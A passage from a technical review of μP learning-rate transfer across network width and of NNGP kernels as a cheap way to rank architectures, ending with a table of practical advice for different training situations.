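μP has also become popular for a practical reason. In fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the standard parametrisation, *Tensor Programs V* found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. Using the narrow network's rate on the widest one gave very bad results or made training diverge. Under μP the best rate for width 128 was also the best for width 8,192. A user can therefore tune a small network and copy its settings to a large one, a procedure called μTransfer.

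In the largest test, the researchers tuned a language model of width 256 with 40 million parameters and copied the settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter model of width 4,096. Tuning took 7% as much computation as pretraining the large model. The large model's validation loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with the original settings. The two runs also differed in numerical precision and attention type, so we cannot attribute the whole gain to the transfer.

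*Tensor Programs V* describes limits to the procedure. The small network should be at least about 256 units wide, and settings that control overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, do not transfer because they depend on the amount of data. The small network must also be wide enough that the best learning rate has stopped changing with width, but not so wide that the network's function has stopped changing too, or there would be no reason to train a larger one. No one has a general explanation of why the best learning rate stops changing first.

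Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that the best rate does settle in one setting: linear networks of any depth trained on the squared error by full gradient descent, with the input and output weights held fixed. Suppose the network has M trained weight matrices between hidden layers, and let K be the matrix with entries x·x′/d. The rate that gives the lowest loss after one step converges to

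(n/M) yᵀKy / |Ky|²

with an error of order 1/√N. For a single training point with x·x = d, this is 1/M. Under the standard parametrisation the best rate after one step goes to zero, and under the NTK parametrisation it grows without bound. For later steps, Hayou proved convergence under μP provided that the limiting loss has a single best rate. Simulations of ReLU networks trained with Adam behaved the same way, but no theorem covers them.

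Experiments in 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that learning rates transfer across width. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) found approximate transfer with Muon, a newer optimiser that updates whole weight matrices, and lower loss than the standard parametrisation as width increased. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that the best rate rose only slightly with width. A simplified rule that does not guarantee feature learning also transferred, suggesting that μP's guarantee is not essential for transfer.

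The evidence against μP's explanation of learning-rate transfer is stronger than the evidence against the transfer itself. The relative change in a layer's output equals the relative change in its weights times an alignment ratio, which measures how much more closely the update lines up with the layer's inputs than the weights do. μP assumes that this ratio grows as √N and makes the updates of wide networks smaller to compensate. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured the ratio in LLaMA language models during training. The assumption held only briefly before the ratio fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, equal relative changes in output require equal relative changes in the weights, so μP makes the updates of wide networks too small.

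Weight decay corrects this if its strength per step stays constant while μP reduces the learning rate, because in the long run the relative size of the updates depends only on the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. With ordinary weight decay, which weakens along with the learning rate, transfer was poor in long runs. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP's learning rates mainly act as a gentler start to training. An exponential learning-rate warmup could largely replace them, although it needed tuning and was slightly less stable at high learning rates. They attribute the failed assumption partly to batch size. Each batch held about a million tokens, far more than the width, whereas the theory takes the width to infinity first.

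Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, isolated a different part of μP, the learning rate of the embedding layer, which stores a vector for each token. They trained transformers with widths from 128 to 2,048 and tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that distinguish μP from the standard parametrisation. Predicting loss from width and learning rate gave about three times the squared error under the standard parametrisation as under μP. Raising only the embedding layer's learning rate in the standard parametrisation essentially closed this gap, and lowering it in μP brought back instabilities. The largest models had about a billion parameters, and each setting had a single run.

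Both studies agree that a rate tuned on a narrow network can work on a wide one, and that a full μP implementation may not be necessary. A rate that transfers across width may still fail across other changes:

- **Depth.** On ImageNet, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that μP transferred well across width at the depth of the tuned model, but underfitted on a much deeper one.
- **Training length.** *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer runs need a smaller peak learning rate and adjusts for this with a separate cube-root rule.
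- **Size in other applications.** For networks that approximate physics calculations, *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) reports that μP generally helped but became unstable at large sizes.

### The kernel as a stand-in for training

The NNGP kernel can be used to rank depths, activation functions, weight variances or whole architectures without training any network, but not widths, because it does not depend on the width N.

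The marginal likelihood gives one such ranking. For the two ReLU inputs 60 degrees apart, with noise variance 0.1 and both targets equal to 1, the log marginal likelihood is −2.68 with one hidden layer and −2.18 with ten. If the targets are 1 and −1, it is −3.51 and −5.20 respectively. The marginal likelihood is therefore 1.6 times higher for the deeper network when the targets are the same, and 5.4 times higher for the shallower one when they are opposite. This ranking applies to infinite Bayesian networks, and the best of them need not correspond to the best trained network.

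In *Towards NNGP-guided Neural Architecture Search* (2020), Park, Lee and colleagues tested a related method on about 423,000 convolutional architectures whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 108 epochs (passes over the training data) was already known. They estimated each kernel by averaging inner products of the last-layer features over a few random initialisations, because many of the architectures have no closed-form kernel. They then ranked the architectures by the accuracy of NNGP regression on validation images, not by marginal likelihood.

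The number of operations in the factorisation grows with the cube of the training set size, which limited them to 8,000 training images. At this size, evaluating a typical architecture with one initialisation and 10,000 validation images takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, roughly a seventeenth of the number needed to train it for four epochs. They measured agreement with the final ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. The NNGP rankings agreed with the final ranking as well as those from 4 or 12 epochs of training did, and took about a tenth as many operations.

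The method was much better at rejecting poor architectures than at finding the best ones. It was often better than 12 epochs of training at predicting whether a network would be above the median, but worse at identifying the top 20%, 5% or 1%. When Park and colleagues kept the 30% of architectures with the highest NNGP accuracy and compared those by short training, the final choice was no worse. Keeping only the top 10% was no better than keeping a random 10%.

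In a test on ImageNet, 10,000 architectures were drawn from a set that designers had already refined. None of the ten with the highest NNGP accuracy was as good as the best of ten chosen at random. Almost every network in this set performs reasonably well, so NNGP accuracy, which mainly detects bad architectures, helps little.

The kernel also ranked networks with few or no residual connections too low. These networks learn slowly at first but improve a lot with long training, which a kernel fixed at initialisation may fail to capture. The NTK did no better and took more computation. On a sample of 1,000 architectures with 100 training images each, its best Kendall's tau was 0.315, compared with 0.336 for the NNGP.

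The kernel is a reasonable way to rule out bad weight variances and depths, such as those that make all inputs look alike, but a poor way to choose among good ones. The evidence that the marginal likelihood can rank trained networks is even weaker, because the large test used accuracy instead.

### Advice by situation

| Situation | Advice | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Small dataset with Gaussian noise | Use NNGP regression directly and fit the weight variances by marginal likelihood. Try a narrow Bayesian network if the kernel fits poorly. | The limit is a theorem for fixed n. Evidence that narrow networks help comes from small experiments. |
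| Large dataset | Use the NNGP as a baseline if its kernel is affordable. Do not expect a network much narrower than n to share its posterior. | Operation counts are exact. Sampling experiments cover only small datasets, so the size of the gap on large ones is a guess. |
| Variational inference | Do not widen a network that uses a mean-field approximation, because its predictions return to the prior. Use exact inference on the last layer, or the NNGP. | A theorem for odd φ and Gaussian noise, supported by experiments with tanh. Results for ReLU are mixed. |
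| Trained network where only accuracy matters | Ignore the Gaussian process limit when choosing a width. Tune learning rates at width 256 or more with μP or a faster input layer, then widen as far as the budget allows. Retune weight decay, and check the rate again if depth or training length changes. | Transfer is a theorem only for linear networks. Experiments support it up to 6.7 billion parameters, but researchers dispute the reason. |
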